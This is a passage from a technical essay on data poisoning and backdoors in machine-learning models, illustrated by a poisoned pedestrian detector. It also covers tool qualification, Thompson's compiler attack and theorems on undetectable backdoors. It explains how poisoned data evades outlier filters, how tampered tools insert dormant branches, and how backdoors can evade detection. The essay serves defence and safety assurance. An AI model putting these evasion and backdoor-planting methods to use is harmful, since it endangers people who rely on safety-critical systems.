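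Checking thirty thousand pictures at a minute each takes 500 hours, or about three months of one person's work, which a car maker could afford. The harder problem is that an auditor may not recognise a poisoned picture when she sees it. If she notices one in ten of the poisoned pictures she sees, she needs to check about 300,000 pictures for the same 95%. If the labels are correct, as in the clean-label attacks, she could look at all million pictures and approve every one. Parsons and Li poisoned 16 of 3,260 training scenes in their attack on lidar detectors, so a random sample of 100 scenes would have about a 39% chance of including at least one poisoned scene. Every label in that scene would be correct, so the auditor would have to notice an odd ball of 250 points beside a car. She could do so if she looked at the scene itself and not only at the boxes.

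Even an obvious labelling error may not alarm an auditor. In a sample of 1,000 pictures she expects about ten honest mistakes, so if she finds an eleventh, she draws the missing bounding box and moves on. This is sensible if errors are independent, because finding one then does little to help her find the others. But a poisoned picture is one of a group, so it is more useful to look for others by the same annotator, from the same week or with the same sticker. An audit that records only the number of errors loses the details needed for that search.

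### Filters for unusual items

A program can examine all one million pictures, and many filters discard whatever looks unlike the rest. Cina and colleagues explain that poisoned examples have to differ a good deal from others with the same label to change what the model learns. An attacker can make the differences smaller, but then each example has less effect.

Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, tested whether an attacker who plans for such filters can get past them. They used five:

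- The first measures how far an item is from the average of its class.
- The second measures the same distance, but only along the line that joins the averages of the two classes.
- The third trains a preliminary model and looks for items that it fits badly.
- The fourth looks for items that depart from the main patterns in the data.
- The fifth measures the distance to an item's fifth-nearest neighbour.

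The models were a spam classifier and a film-review classifier, both linear, meaning that they add up weighted features of an item to choose between two classes. Each filter discarded the most unusual 5% of each class, and the attacker could add poisoned items amounting to at most 3% of the clean data, or about 124 emails for the spam classifier. With clean data, the spam classifier misclassified 3% of emails and the film-review classifier misclassified 12% of reviews. After the attacks, the error rates were 24% and 29%, even with the filters in place.

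The attackers got past the fifth filter by placing their poisoned items close together, so that each had near neighbours and looked normal. The first two filters are harder to fool this way, because a few items can't move the average of a class very far. For these filters, the attackers calculated which items would do the most damage while staying within the permitted distance. Koh and colleagues also proved that, for linear models of this kind and a fixed filter, two distinct poisoned items, one in each class, can have the same effect as a larger variety if the attacker repeats them often enough. The attacker can get the repeats past a check for exact duplicates by adding a little random noise to each copy.

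These results don't carry over directly to a pedestrian detector. The attackers knew the clean training data, the test data and the training procedure, and they wanted to make the model worse overall. A customer who tested a spam filter with a 24% error rate would reject it. A backdoor needs to change much less of a model's behaviour, which ought to make the poison easier to hide, but the experiments didn't test this. The filters also stopped every older attack that the team tried, since those attacks took no account of defences. Filtering is therefore still useful against attackers who don't plan for it.

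Two methods from 2018 and 2019 use a network's internal responses, instead of the raw data, to find poisoned pictures. The supplier trains a model on the suspect data and records its internal response to each picture. With spectral signatures, the supplier finds the direction in which the responses of one class vary most and discards the pictures that lie furthest along it. With activation clustering, the supplier splits the responses of each class into two groups and treats a small, separate group as suspicious. Both methods assume that poisoned pictures, which share a trigger, will produce different responses from clean pictures with the same label.

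A rough calculation shows why spectral signatures have trouble with small amounts of poison. Let p be the poisoned share of a class, d the distance between the average responses to poisoned and clean pictures, and s² the variance of the clean responses in the direction where they vary most. The poison adds about p·d² to the variance along the line between the two averages. The method can reliably find that line only if p·d² is larger than s², so d must exceed s/√p. This threshold is about 10s if 1% of the class is poisoned and 100s if 0.01% is. Below it, the direction of greatest variance may reflect something harmless, such as the difference between day and night.

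*Not All Poisons are Created Equal* (2022) criticises both methods, along with simpler distance filters, for assuming that poison lies far from the clean data. According to the paper, stronger attacks can easily break these defences by placing poisoned items near one another or by optimising each item to evade detection. The paper proposes a rival defence, so its criticism is not independent, but experiments by Koh and colleagues support it for the simpler filters.

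Missing boxes are a further difficulty because these methods compare items that share a label. A woman with no box has no label, so the methods cannot compare her with other pedestrians. The supplier would have to compare whole pictures or patches of background, where one person is a small part of the scene.

Filtering can also make a product less safe. Discarding the most unusual 5% of a million pictures removes 50,000 pictures to get rid of 100 poisoned ones. The most unusual pictures of pedestrians include people in wheelchairs, people in costumes and people carrying ladders, all of whom the team must include to meet the coverage requirements. The Bureau of Indian Standards text of TR 5469 warns of models that favour common data and overlook extreme but critical conditions. Automatic discarding could cause this problem, so in a safety-related product it is better to send unusual pictures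 to a human reviewer, although detection then depends again on that person recognising the poison.

### Failure analysis of the training process

TR 5469 suggests a process FMEA of training but gives little guidance on how to do one. *Introducing The ML FMEA*, by Schmitt, Seifert and colleagues, mostly from the self-driving truck company Torc Robotics, provides a detailed method. It divides machine learning into eleven steps, from requesting data to analysing feedback on the finished model, and lists possible failures, causes and remedies for each step in a template that teams can adapt. For the "validate data" step, the remedies include checking that records have the right structure and looking for outliers, missing values and duplicates.

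Failure mode and effects analysis can rank failures by multiplying ratings for severity, occurrence and difficulty of detection, usually on scales from 1 to 10. Suppose a team rates poisoned labels 10 for severity because somebody may die, 1 for occurrence because it has never seen a case, and 10 for detection because none of its checks would find them. The product is 100, so poisoned labels would rank below ordinary labelling mistakes, which might be rated 7, 4 and 6 for a product of 168. Past experience is a useful guide to how often tired annotators will make mistakes, but a low occurrence rating for attacks mostly reflects the fact that nobody has caught one yet.

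The template includes a security failure at the step where data enter the company's systems. Schmitt and colleagues describe it as a breach that compromises sensitive data and leads to ethical and legal issues, which sounds more like theft than tampering. Their remedies, encryption, access controls and audit logs, would also make tampering harder. They would not stop the bribed annotator, whose pictures arrive through the proper channel already mislabelled.

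Process FMEA also considers failures one at a time, and Abbaspour and colleagues note that it can miss interactions between them. In the running example, the damage occurs because both the pictures' labels come from one firm and the supplier takes its test set from the same delivery. Each weakness looks tolerable in its own row of the table. The template's effect on real projects is also unproven, since Schmitt and colleagues leave a worked demonstration to later work.

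### What ordinary controls catch

Data-quality controls catch crude attacks. If an attacker swaps the labels on 5% of the pictures, a random sample of 1,000 will contain about 50 wrong labels, far more than honest annotators would normally produce. If the attacker inserts 10,000 copies of the same scene, a duplicate check will find them, even if they are resized or compressed. The check can use perceptual hashing, for example, which gives similar pictures similar codes. Abbaspour and colleagues describe using this method to find overlap between training and test sets, but it would also reveal a mass of near-copies. Format checks catch records damaged by a clumsy attacker or a failing disk.

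A more powerful check for the yellow sticker is to compare the labels with the output of another model. The same Qualcomm paper describes a pipeline that uses general-purpose image models to look for annotation errors, partly because people are slow at finding unpredictable ones. Such a pipeline would detect the woman and flag the missing box around her. Schmitt and colleagues similarly recommend checking that data from different sensors agree. If the recording vehicle also carried lidar, the point cloud would show something standing where the labels show empty road.

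The program examines every picture, so the attacker gains nothing from poisoning only a few. But it will also report thousands of honest labelling mistakes and many false alarms, and a hundred poisoned pictures can be lost among them. Sorting the reports by what the people in the pictures have in common makes the poisoned ones easier to find, because honest mistakes are unlikely to be concentrated on people with yellow stickers. The check fails if the image firm drew its boxes with the same model that the supplier uses to check them, since the model will mostly produce the same boxes again. It also doesn't help against clean-label poisoning, because the labels in that attack are correct.

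### Changes that would make poisoning harder

The simplest improvement is to have two people at different firms label the same pictures without seeing each other's work, and to send disagreements to a third person. Doing this for a random 30,000 of the million pictures gives the same 95% chance of including a poisoned one as the audit did. The second annotator can expose a missing box without suspecting anything, because she draws it herself and her label then disagrees with the first. An auditor sees a finished label and might accept it out of habit. The attacker now has to bribe somebody at each firm, or change the picture instead of the label.

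Using several sources for each class of object limits how much of the data any one attacker controls. Cina and colleagues recommend varying when and where the data are collected among the parties involved. The Bureau of Indian Standards text (clause 10.2.4) similarly suggests that redundant AI components can use different training data and separate labelling rules so that they don't share the same faults. Several sources would help most against the accidental backdoor that came from one town's labelling of riders in yellow jackets, because other towns would supply such riders with boxes. They help less against a trigger chosen for its rarity, since the other firms' pictures may contain no yellow stickers to counter the attacker's.

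Logs of who labelled or changed each file help a supplier trace poisoned data once some has been found, though they don't detect it themselves. Suppose the bribed annotator labelled 5,000 pictures, 100 of them poisoned. If an auditor finds one and the log shows who labelled it, the supplier can recheck all 5,000 in about two weeks, at a minute each. Without the log, it would have to start checking the remaining million. The image firm therefore needs to deliver the pictures with a record of which annotator labelled each one.

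Finally, the supplier can freeze each version of the dataset once the checks are complete and compute a cryptographic hash of it, a short code that changes if anybody alters a single bit. If the training computer computes the same code before training starts, the engineers know that they are using the pictures the auditors approved. This stops the substitution through expired web domains that Carlini and colleagues described. It does not detect pictures that were poisoned before the freeze, so the supplier also needs a record of where the data came from and who handled them.

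## Confidence in training tools, and proof of where data and models came from

The hash protects the pictures on their way to the training computer, but it does not protect the detector from a tampered tool that works on it there or afterwards. Safety standards' rules for development tools mostly concern accidental errors rather than tampering.

### How safety standards classify tools

Clause 7.4.4 of IEC 61508-3 sorts development tools into three classes, which EL-Sayed (2024) describes in *IEC 61508*, a presentation from the certification company UL Solutions. A T1 tool, such as a text editor, produces nothing that can end up in the safety system's executable code or data. A T2 tool helps engineers test or verify the system, so a fault in it can hide a defect but can't directly create one. A T3 tool, such as a compiler, produces output that contributes directly or indirectly to the executable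 code.

The training framework belongs in T3 because the executable code uses the detector's parameters as data. The program annotators use to draw boxes arguably belongs there too, since its output indirectly affects the parameters. But an annex in the Bureau of Indian Standards text of TR 5469, which applies IEC 61508-3 to AI, treats verified software as relevant to running a model and not to collecting its data. A brake supplier that follows the annex would probably leave the annotation program off its list of tools.

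For a T3 tool, the supplier needs evidence that the tool conforms to its specification or documentation, and must qualify every new version. EL-Sayed objects that these demands don't increase with the SIL and that the standard requires no risk analysis of the tools. T1 tools need no qualification, and examples of T1 include configuration control tools, which store files and supply the right version of each. If such a tool gives the training script an altered folder of pictures, it changes the detector, just as a faulty compiler would.

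The planned third edition also takes account of how well the user can detect a tool's errors. In the scheme that EL-Sayed presents, a tool that generates part of a safety function with the highest safety impact needs the lowest of four confidence levels if its errors show directly in its input or output, and the highest if the user cannot detect them.

Clause 11 of ISO 26262-8 already rates tools in a similar way. ZVEI's *Software for Safety-Related Automotive Systems* (2020), a guideline from the German electrical manufacturers' association, explains the two ratings involved. Tool impact is TI1 if engineers can argue that a malfunction of the tool could neither introduce an error into the product nor fail to detect one, and TI2 otherwise. Tool error detection is TD1 if they are highly confident of preventing or detecting a malfunction and its wrong output, TD2 if they are moderately confident,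 and TD3 otherwise. The two ratings determine the tool confidence level (TCL):

| | TD1 | TD2 | TD3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TI1 | TCL1 | TCL1 | TCL1 |
| TI2 | TCL1 | TCL2 | TCL3 |

A high tool confidence level (TCL) means that engineers need a lot of confidence in the tool and have to get it by qualifying it, whereas a TCL1 tool needs no qualification.

### The training framework as a TCL3 tool

If the framework that trains the pedestrian detector computes its updates wrongly, the detector will be wrong, so the framework's impact is TI2. To rate detection, Guo (2022) compares a training tool with a code generator in *Renesas FuSa Support for Automotive (4)*, a chip maker's article on AI tools. A malfunctioning code generator would very likely produce code that doesn't compile, so somebody would notice. A malfunctioning training tool still produces a network, and it is almost impossible to tell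 whether the network is correct by examining it. Guo therefore chooses TD3, which gives TCL3.

Guo's worked example is a network trained in TensorFlow, a widely used framework, with 500 images for training and 500 for testing. The company could qualify TensorFlow, which is difficult for a free, open-source program. Or it could use far more images and claim TD1, arguing that it would now very probably detect any error. TensorFlow would then be TCL1 and need no qualification.

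That argument is reasonable for bugs that make the detector generally worse. But a compromised framework could add its own training examples of people with yellow stickers, and the detector would still score well on 50,000 clean pictures. The supplier would then have skipped qualifying the framework because of tests that the backdoored detector passes.

ZVEI's table of examples has a similar weakness. In one example, a configuration management tool might deliver a corrupted file. The guideline rates detection as TD1 whether the file's checksum is compared with an external database or with the tool's own. Either comparison would detect corruption caused by a failing disk. But an intruder who controls the tool can change both the file and the checksum in its database, so only the external comparison would detect the change. In another example, engineers generate the same code with two different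 generators and compare the results, on the grounds that both are unlikely to fail in the same way. If the generators share a component, an attacker who altered it could make both produce the same wrong code.

The ratings also cover only malfunctions. Analog Devices' *ISO 26262 Essentials* describes tool error detection as confidence that engineers will prevent or detect "a malfunction and its corresponding erroneous output". A framework that correctly trains a model on the image firm's data, missing boxes included, has not malfunctioned, and even a perfectly qualified framework would reproduce the yellow-sticker backdoor.

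### Whether qualification would reveal a compromise

ISO 26262 offers four ways to qualify a TCL2 or TCL3 tool: confidence from use, evaluation of the tool's development process, validation of the tool, and development to a safety standard. The standard recommends or highly recommends each method, depending on the TCL and the ASIL, and expects a suitable combination, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *Demystifying EDA Support for ISO 26262 Tool Qualification*. For a TCL3 tool at ASIL D, the standard highly recommends validation and development to a safety standard.

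**Confidence from use** means that the tool has a good record. EL-Sayed describes a SIL 2 product whose developers justify their compiler by its good reputation in the industry and their own successful use of it on many projects. A more rigorous argument would count hours of use without failure. By the constant-rate formula used for the relay, an engineer who wants to be 95% confident that a program averages at least a million hours between failures needs about three million failure-free hours, or about 4.6 million for 99% confidence.

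The calculation assumes that future use will resemble past use. A framework altered to act only when it trains a pedestrian detector could run for billions of hours on other projects without a fault. The good record also comes from earlier releases, and an attacker would probably put malicious code in a new one. The Bureau of Indian Standards annex says certified training tools are difficult to get because developers train with ready-made commercial software, and it suggests considering confidence from use. It adds that TensorRT, which prepares a trained model to run, is certified. Developers of learned components may therefore rely most on confidence from use, which is the weakest kind of evidence against tampering.

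**Evaluation of the development process** is more promising. An assessor might discover that one person can publish a release of the framework without anyone else reviewing it. That would reveal an opportunity for an attack, but not whether anyone has used it. Large frameworks also depend on dozens of packages that other people maintain, which an assessment of the framework's own team doesn't cover.

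**Validation** means running the tool on cases where the right answer is known. This would catch a compromise only if the malicious code acted during the validation. The code could first check the size of the dataset or the names of the classes, and stay inactive on the small test sets that validators use. Wheeler (2010) writes in *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* that testing compilers on large numbers of random programs is "extremely unlikely to find maliciously corrupted compilers".

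Development to a safety standard requires written specifications, reviews and tests, and each added reviewer is another person a dishonest developer has to get past. But the assessors certify a particular version, and the supplier may have downloaded something else under the same name. The supplier can easily check for this by comparing the hash of the installed file with that of the certified one, provided the reference hash comes from a source the attacker doesn't control.

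### Thompson's compiler

The oldest well-known argument about compromised tools concerns a tool whose source code is clean. Thompson (1984) presented it in *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, his Turing Award lecture. His example was the C compiler, which was itself written in C, so programmers built each new version by running its source code through the existing one.

Thompson first changed the compiler's source so that, when compiling the Unix login command, the compiler added an instruction to accept a password of Thompson's as well as the user's own. Anyone who read the compiler's source would have seen this, so he added a second change that made the compiler insert both changes whenever it compiled itself. He built this version once, installed it as the official compiler, and deleted both changes from the source.

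From then on, programmers could read all the compiler's source and rebuild it without removing either change, because the installed compiler put both back each time, with "no trace in source anywhere". Thompson concluded that you can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself. He had read about the idea in a US Air Force study of the Multics operating system, which Wheeler identifies as Karger and Schell's 1974 report.

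Wheeler recounts that Thompson also got another group at Bell Labs to accept the altered compiler. The group never noticed the change, which Thompson had hidden by modifying the program that displays compiled code. He later gave assurances that the compiler never left Bell Labs.

A brake supplier that has read all the source code of its training framework is in the same position as those programmers, because compilers produced both the training program it runs and the instructions in the car.

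### Compiling twice with an unrelated compiler

Wheeler's reply to Thompson, diverse double-compiling, uses a second compiler with a different origin. Suppose the supplier suspects compiler A, has A's source code, and owns an unrelated compiler T. In the simplest case, where A was built with an earlier copy of itself from the same source, the check works like this:

1. Compile A's source with T. The result, X, contains different instructions from A, because T translates programs in its own way. But X should behave as A's source specifies.
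2. Compile A's source again, this time with X. Call the result Y.
3. Compare Y with A, bit for bit.

If A has not been tampered with, A and Y are translations of the same source by programs that behave identically, so they should match exactly. If A contains Thompson's changes, it has instructions that Y lacks. Wheeler formally proved that the method works under stated assumptions and demonstrated it on four compilers, including a small, maliciously corrupted Lisp compiler and GCC, a large industrial compiler.

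The attacker can still defeat the check by corrupting T as well, but he doesn't know which compiler the supplier will choose, so he would have to corrupt every compiler that anyone might use. A match also shows only that A corresponds to its source. If the source itself contains malicious code, a reader could find it there, but Y would contain it too and the files would match.

The method is practical because it compares files exactly. Checking whether two files are identical is trivial, but Wheeler points out that it is impossible in general to decide whether two different programs always do the same thing.

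### Why the method is hard to apply to training

Training the detector in two unrelated frameworks and comparing the parameter files would not show whether either framework had been tampered with, because the files would differ even if neither had.

Engineers can easily remove some of the differences by choosing the same seed for the random starting parameters and the random order of the pictures. Differences caused by rounding are harder to remove. A computer rounds after each addition, so the result can depend on the order. In ordinary double-precision arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001 and 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. A graphics processor adds up thousands of contributions to each update in parallel, and their order can change from run to run. Two frameworks will also arrange the sums differently. A tiny difference in one parameter changes the next update, and after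 many thousands of updates the two files no longer match.

Wheeler's method avoids this because T's peculiarities affect only how X is written, not what X does, so they disappear when X compiles the source again. Training has no equivalent second step, so the peculiarities of each framework remain in the finished parameters. The supplier would have to compare the behaviour of two different networks instead. The networks will give different outputs for some ordinary pictures even if neither is malicious, and a suspicious difference will appear only if a test picture contains a yellow sticker.

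The supplier can repeat the training with the same programs on another computer. It first checks its compiler by Wheeler's method and builds the framework from source. It then fixes the random seed, forces sums to be computed in a fixed order, and has different staff run the training on two separate machines of the same type. If the parameter files have the same hash, an intruder who interfered with the training would have had to do so identically on both machines. This requires a second training run, which is practical for a network of about 7.5 million parameters like SMIRK's. A customer usually cannot repeat the training of a large pretrained model, because it has neither the publisher's training data nor the computing power.

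Repeating the training would expose an intruder's changes to one machine's script or data, but not poisoned pictures, since both runs would learn from them in the same way.

Exact comparison works better for the steps after training. Exporting a network and compiling it for a chip need no random numbers, so with some care two machines can produce identical files. The supplier can then compare the files to detect a tampered copy of the compiler on one machine. If the compiler was already corrupted when the supplier obtained it, both copies will insert the same backdoor, so the supplier also needs Wheeler's method.

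### Recorded compromises

In December 2022, attackers hijacked a package that PyTorch's nightly builds depended on. Developers assemble a nightly build every night from their latest code, so each build has almost no record of use. Childress and colleagues list the case, like the malware found in Hugging Face models, as a supply chain breach rather than a backdoored model.

They also report forensic scans that found something closer to Thompson's attack. Tampered export tools for two common formats, ONNX and TensorFlow, added dormant branches to harmless network designs only when writing the networks to a file. An engineer who inspected the design before export would have found nothing. The branches change a network's structure but not what it learned.

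The survey also lists the structural backdoors in round 15 of TrojAI, a US government benchmark, as a real-world incident from 2024. The benchmark is a collection of models with backdoors planted to test detectors, so it is better evidence that researchers take the threat seriously than that anyone has carried out such an attack.

None of these is a confirmed case of attackers using a training tool to change what a working model had learned. This is only limited reassurance, because such an attack would be harder to notice than stolen passwords or malware. Security staff look for the damage those cause, while a detector with a backdoor passes its tests and may never encounter its trigger.

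### What signatures and records prove

Digital signatures protect files more strongly than hashes alone. The publisher computes the file's hash, then uses a private key, a secret number that only the publisher should have, to compute a signature from it. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. A valid signature proves that someone with the private key signed this file and that nobody has altered it since.

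A valid signature doesn't prove that the contents were clean when the publisher signed them. The image firm can validly sign a delivery with a hundred boxes missing, and someone who uploads a backdoored model to a public repository can sign the model. If an engineer signs the detector after a tampered tool has exported it, the signature can reveal later changes but not the backdoor. Anyone who steals the private key can also produce valid signatures.

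Build provenance is a signed record of how a file was made. It lists the source code, the tools and their versions, and the hash of the result. The computer that did the build should produce the record automatically so that a developer can't enter false details. A customer can then reject a package that has the right name but no record linking it to the project's source. The record is only as trustworthy as the computer that wrote it. It also wouldn't have exposed Thompson's backdoor, because it would have correctly listed the official compiler and the clean source.

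For a learned component, the equivalent record would contain the hashes of the frozen dataset, the pretrained model, the training script and the trained parameters, as well as the framework version, the seed and the type of computer. With this record, another team can repeat the training and check whether it gets the same parameter file. If the record leaves out the seed, a different result could mean either tampering or chance.

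A bill of materials is an inventory of everything that went into a product. For ordinary software it lists packages and versions, and for AI it also needs to list datasets and pretrained models. It doesn't show whether any of them is safe, and a dishonest or careless supplier can leave things out. It is useful once a component is found to be compromised. After the PyTorch hijack, for example, a supplier with a complete list for each training run could have looked up which detectors it had trained with the affected build. The list has to include each package's dependencies, because the attackers took over a dependency of PyTorch and an entry reading only "PyTorch" would have missed it.

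Safety engineers already keep part of this inventory. If a T2 or T3 tool generates part of the official product files, clause 7.4.4 of IEC 61508-3 requires configuration management to record information about the tool with those files. Adding the datasets, the pretrained model and the smaller packages to that record would take less work than keeping a separate one for the security department, and both departments would use the same list.

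## Why tests and verification cannot rule out a dormant backdoor

With complete records, the brake supplier can trace how the detector was developed. But to find out whether it ignores people with yellow stickers, the supplier has to examine the finished model, usually by running it on many pictures.

### What clean tests establish

A rule like the one for a training tool's failure-free hours applies to tests. If the detector passes n independent, randomly chosen tests, engineers can be 95% confident that it fails on less than about 3/n of inputs drawn the same way. Three million tests without a failure therefore support a claim of fewer than about one failure per million inputs.

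The claim covers only inputs from the same distribution as the tests. Suppose the attacker chose a sticker with a printed pattern that one pedestrian in 10^12 carries by chance, instead of a plain yellow one, which people might wear by chance. The chance that three million random pictures include the pattern is about three in a million. For a 95% chance of including it, the supplier would need about three trillion pictures, which would take 95 years to test at a thousand pictures a second.

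The supplier's figure can still be correct. If a million cars each pass 10,000 pedestrians a year, the pattern will appear in front of one of them about once a century, and an ordinary safety analysis could reasonably ignore it. But the attacker can print the pattern and stick it on somebody's bag tomorrow, and the chance that a car fails to detect that person is then close to 1.

Real detectors also never pass three million tests in a row. SMIRK's 7% limit would allow 210,000 misses in three million pictures, and someone would have to notice which one had the printed pattern.

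Testers can deliberately change the mix of test images and add patterns to them. They cannot try every pattern, since a ten-by-ten square of black or white pixels alone has about 10^30 versions. Still, trying coloured squares, stickers and everyday objects takes little effort and could well expose a trigger as plain as the yellow square that Gu and colleagues put on stop signs.

Readers of a test report from the detector's developers also need to know what the developers mean by "validation". According to the Bureau of Indian Standards text of TR 5469 (clause 9.1), machine learning engineers use the word for a check that training has converged, while safety engineers mean something quite different. A converged model is ready for testing but has not yet been shown to work well.

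### Coverage and proofs

With ordinary software, safety engineers also measure which parts of the program their tests have run. A secret command that turns off the brakes would sit in a branch that no normal test enters, so its lines would show up as untested and somebody could read them.

A neural network has few branches and runs nearly the same calculations on every picture, so one test picture can cover almost all the code. Clause 9.2.3 of TR 5469 gives a more general reason why coverage works badly for neural networks. The structure of ordinary software corresponds to some degree to the structure of the problem, which makes testing efficient. Most models fitted to data lack this correspondence, so many existing techniques, including those in the safety standards, work inefficiently on them or not at all.

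Neuron coverage is one attempt to measure how thoroughly a network has been tested. It is the share of the network's neurons, the small units that add up weighted inputs, that at least one test has strongly activated. A neuron that stays inactive in every test is worth investigating. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues, 2026) describes fine-pruning, a defence that removes such neurons on the hypothesis that backdoors concentrate in them. But a backdoor can also depend on an unusual combination of neurons that ordinary pictures routinely activate individually. A hundred neurons that are either on or off have about 10^30 combinations, and tests can reach full neuron coverage while trying very few of them.

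Backdoors in the architecture are a partial exception. According to Childress and colleagues, a simple inspection of the design may reveal an obvious branch, but attackers can split the logic over several layers so that no single part looks malicious.

A robustness proof covers far more pictures than anybody could test. It establishes that the network gives the same answer for every picture close to a given one, for instance every picture in which no pixel differs by more than two brightness steps out of 255. The yellow sticker changes a few hundred pixels by much more than that, so the proof doesn't cover pictures that contain it.

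Engineers could instead prove that no change inside a small patch of an image alters the detector's answer. This would cover a trigger such as a sticker, but only in the images used for the proof, and those don't include the pedestrian who steps off the kerb two years later. Enlarging the patch helps only up to a point, because a good detector should change its answer when the patch is big enough to cover a whole person. Childress and colleagues add that formal verification scales poorly.

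### Searching the finished model

Trigger inversion searches for an input change that causes a chosen wrong output. Neural Cleanse, a well-known version for image classifiers, uses an optimiser to search, for each class, for the smallest change that makes the model assign pictures of other classes to that class. If one class needs a far smaller change than the rest, the method flags the model. For the pedestrian detector, the supplier would look for the smallest change that makes the boxes around people disappear.

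If Neural Cleanse finds a trigger, such as a small yellow square, engineers can confirm the backdoor by pasting the square onto new pictures and seeing that the system no longer detects the pedestrians in them. If it finds nothing, they know only that this search found no trigger of the kind it looks for. It can miss triggers spread over the whole picture, such as a faint overlay or a slight warping.

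In weight analysis, an analyst computes statistics of a network's parameters without running the network, and compares them with those of models known to be clean and models known to have backdoors. The resulting score depends heavily on how closely the reference models resemble the suspect one.

Interpretability research tries to establish what happens inside the network. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied language models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters in which a fixed trigger made the model continue English text in French or German. It used sparse autoencoders, which are auxiliary networks trained to break a model's internal activity into many separate features. Some features distinguished triggered prompts from other prompts almost perfectly, but these features did not necessarily control the change of language.

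The researchers in that experiment knew the trigger, so they could compare prompts with and without it. An engineer who does not know about the yellow sticker cannot make such a comparison. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of this kind of research, adds that methods for decoding information from a network's internal activity do not establish whether the network uses that information.

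### Backdoors that no efficient search can find

A better search might find backdoors that these methods miss, but *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim et al., 2022) proved that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, some backdoors can defeat every practical search.

Their definition compares two training procedures. An honest trainer returns a classifier h. A dishonest one returns a classifier h̃ and keeps a secret key, with which he can slightly change any input so that h̃ changes its answer. Now let D be any algorithm that examines a model and outputs 1 if it suspects a backdoor. The backdoor is undetectable if, for every efficient D, the distinguishing advantage

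| Pr[D(h̃) = 1] − Pr[D(h) = 1] |

is close to zero. An advantage of 0 is no better than guessing, and an advantage of 1 means that D is always right. "Efficient" means that the running time of D grows no faster than some polynomial in the size of the model. It follows that triggered inputs must be vanishingly rare in ordinary data, or D could spot the difference by measuring accuracy.

In the black-box version, D can only feed inputs to the model and look at the answers. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that a dishonest trainer can put such a backdoor into any model if secure digital signatures exist. As with a signature, only someone with the key can produce a valid trigger. No efficient tester can find any input on which the altered model differs from the original, so running three billion tests instead of three million would not help. Ngo, Chattopadhyay and Maitra have since implemented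 such a backdoor for image classifiers in *Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks* (2025).

The black-box theorem matters less to the brake supplier, who has the parameter file, because, as Eggen and colleagues point out, anyone who inspects the weights can easily discover this backdoor. A vehicle maker that receives a sealed braking unit can only test it as a black box. The signature that activates the backdoor also has to arrive without a single wrong bit. Goldwasser and colleagues give the example of a dishonest loan applicant, who can manage this by changing the last digits of the amount on the form. A sticker seen through rain by a moving camera probably can't deliver the signature that exactly, so an attacker would need access to the signal between the camera and the network.

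In the white-box version, D gets the complete model and the training data, and the proofs cover only two simple types of model. The first, random Fourier features, applies random calculations to the data before a simple learned step. Its proof assumes that certain lattice problems are hard. The second is a network with a single hidden layer of random weights. Its proof assumes the hardness of sparse PCA, the problem of deciding whether random-looking data points vary slightly more along one hidden direction that involves only a few coordinates. Most specialists believe no efficient algorithm can solve this problem in the relevant range.

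In both cases the dishonest trainer runs the prescribed algorithm on the prescribed data and tampers only with the random numbers. Repeating the training from a recorded seed would reproduce the backdoor. To rule out this tampering, the customer would have to supply the random numbers or have proof that nobody chose them.

The white-box theorems of 2022 do not cover networks with many trained layers, such as SMIRK's, and several groups tried to extend them to such networks in 2026. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues, 2026) offers a proof for pretrained image classifiers, including convolutional networks and vision transformers, that telling the altered models from clean ones is at least as hard as sparse PCA. The paper also reports tests on nine combinations of network and dataset, including a dataset of German traffic signs. Three existing detectors,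 including Neural Cleanse, had an average advantage of 0.12, which is roughly what a detector would score if it flagged 22% of the backdoored models and 10% of the clean ones.

The guarantee depends on what counts as a clean model. Choudhary and colleagues compare the backdoored network with a copy of the original to which they added random noise, and they prove that under certain conditions the noise changes none of the answers. Eggen and colleagues object that trained networks don't naturally contain such noise, and that the proof also requires a type of neuron that newer designs increasingly avoid. A customer with a hash of the original file could detect the change at once. Accuracy on clean pictures also fell by 1.5 to 8.5 percentage points.

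Eggen and colleagues altered two common designs, ResNet-18 and a vision transformer, and conjecture, without claiming a proof, that nobody can tell the altered parameters from clean ones in practice. None of the five defences they tried, including fine-pruning and Neural Cleanse, removed the backdoor without making the model unusable. They also argue that every trained classifier already contains internal directions that an attacker could find and exploit without having to plant a channel.

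A stronger kind of guarantee comes from Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*. The theorems above leave open that somebody with unlimited computing time could find the backdoor. Here the honest and dishonest procedures produce parameter files with almost the same probabilities, so even unlimited time gives only a small advantage. The theorem covers deep networks under three constraints:

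- The first layer is a fixed random matrix that compresses the input.
- In the remaining layers, small changes can't cause very large ones, or the reverse.
- The inputs are whole numbers in a limited range.

If the first layer compresses n numbers into m, the bound on the advantage is about √(m/n), apart from logarithmic factors. Compressing 10,000 numbers into 100 gives a bound of about 0.1, which is not negligible, so the guarantee becomes strong only with much heavier compression.

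The backdoor described by Bogdanov and colleagues lets an attacker change an input a great deal while the output barely changes. Under standard assumptions, nobody without the secret can do this as well. The yellow sticker, by contrast, causes a large change in the answer through a small change in the picture. Bogdanov and colleagues suggest that attackers could still use their kind of backdoor to craft false negatives, such as a missed pedestrian, but their experiments are preliminary and use small pictures of clothes.

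They also point out that in the older lattice-based construction, from 2022, someone without the key can find misleading inputs at least as strong as the key holder's. Proving that nobody can detect a backdoor therefore doesn't show that it gives its owner any special power.

These results also limit robustness proofs. Goldwasser and colleagues show that if someone could plant an undetectable backdoor in a training method that produced perfectly robust classifiers, the backdoored classifier would look exactly like a robust one, but every input would have a nearby one that it gets wrong. A fast and reliable method for certifying robustness would tell the two classifiers apart, so no such method could exist if the backdoor is undetectable.

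### What poisoned data alone can hide

All these theorems assume an attacker who controls the training or the parameters, and the image firm controls neither. Goldwasser and colleagues thought that data poisoning would probably not produce undetectable backdoors, and *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves something close to that.

Suppose an attacker plants a rule for recognising triggers by labelling 10,000 examples according to the rule and letting ordinary training run. Anyone else with 10,000 examples labelled by the same rule can run the same training and get a model that recognises the triggers too. So if a rule is too hard for the defender to learn, it is also too hard for the attacker to plant.

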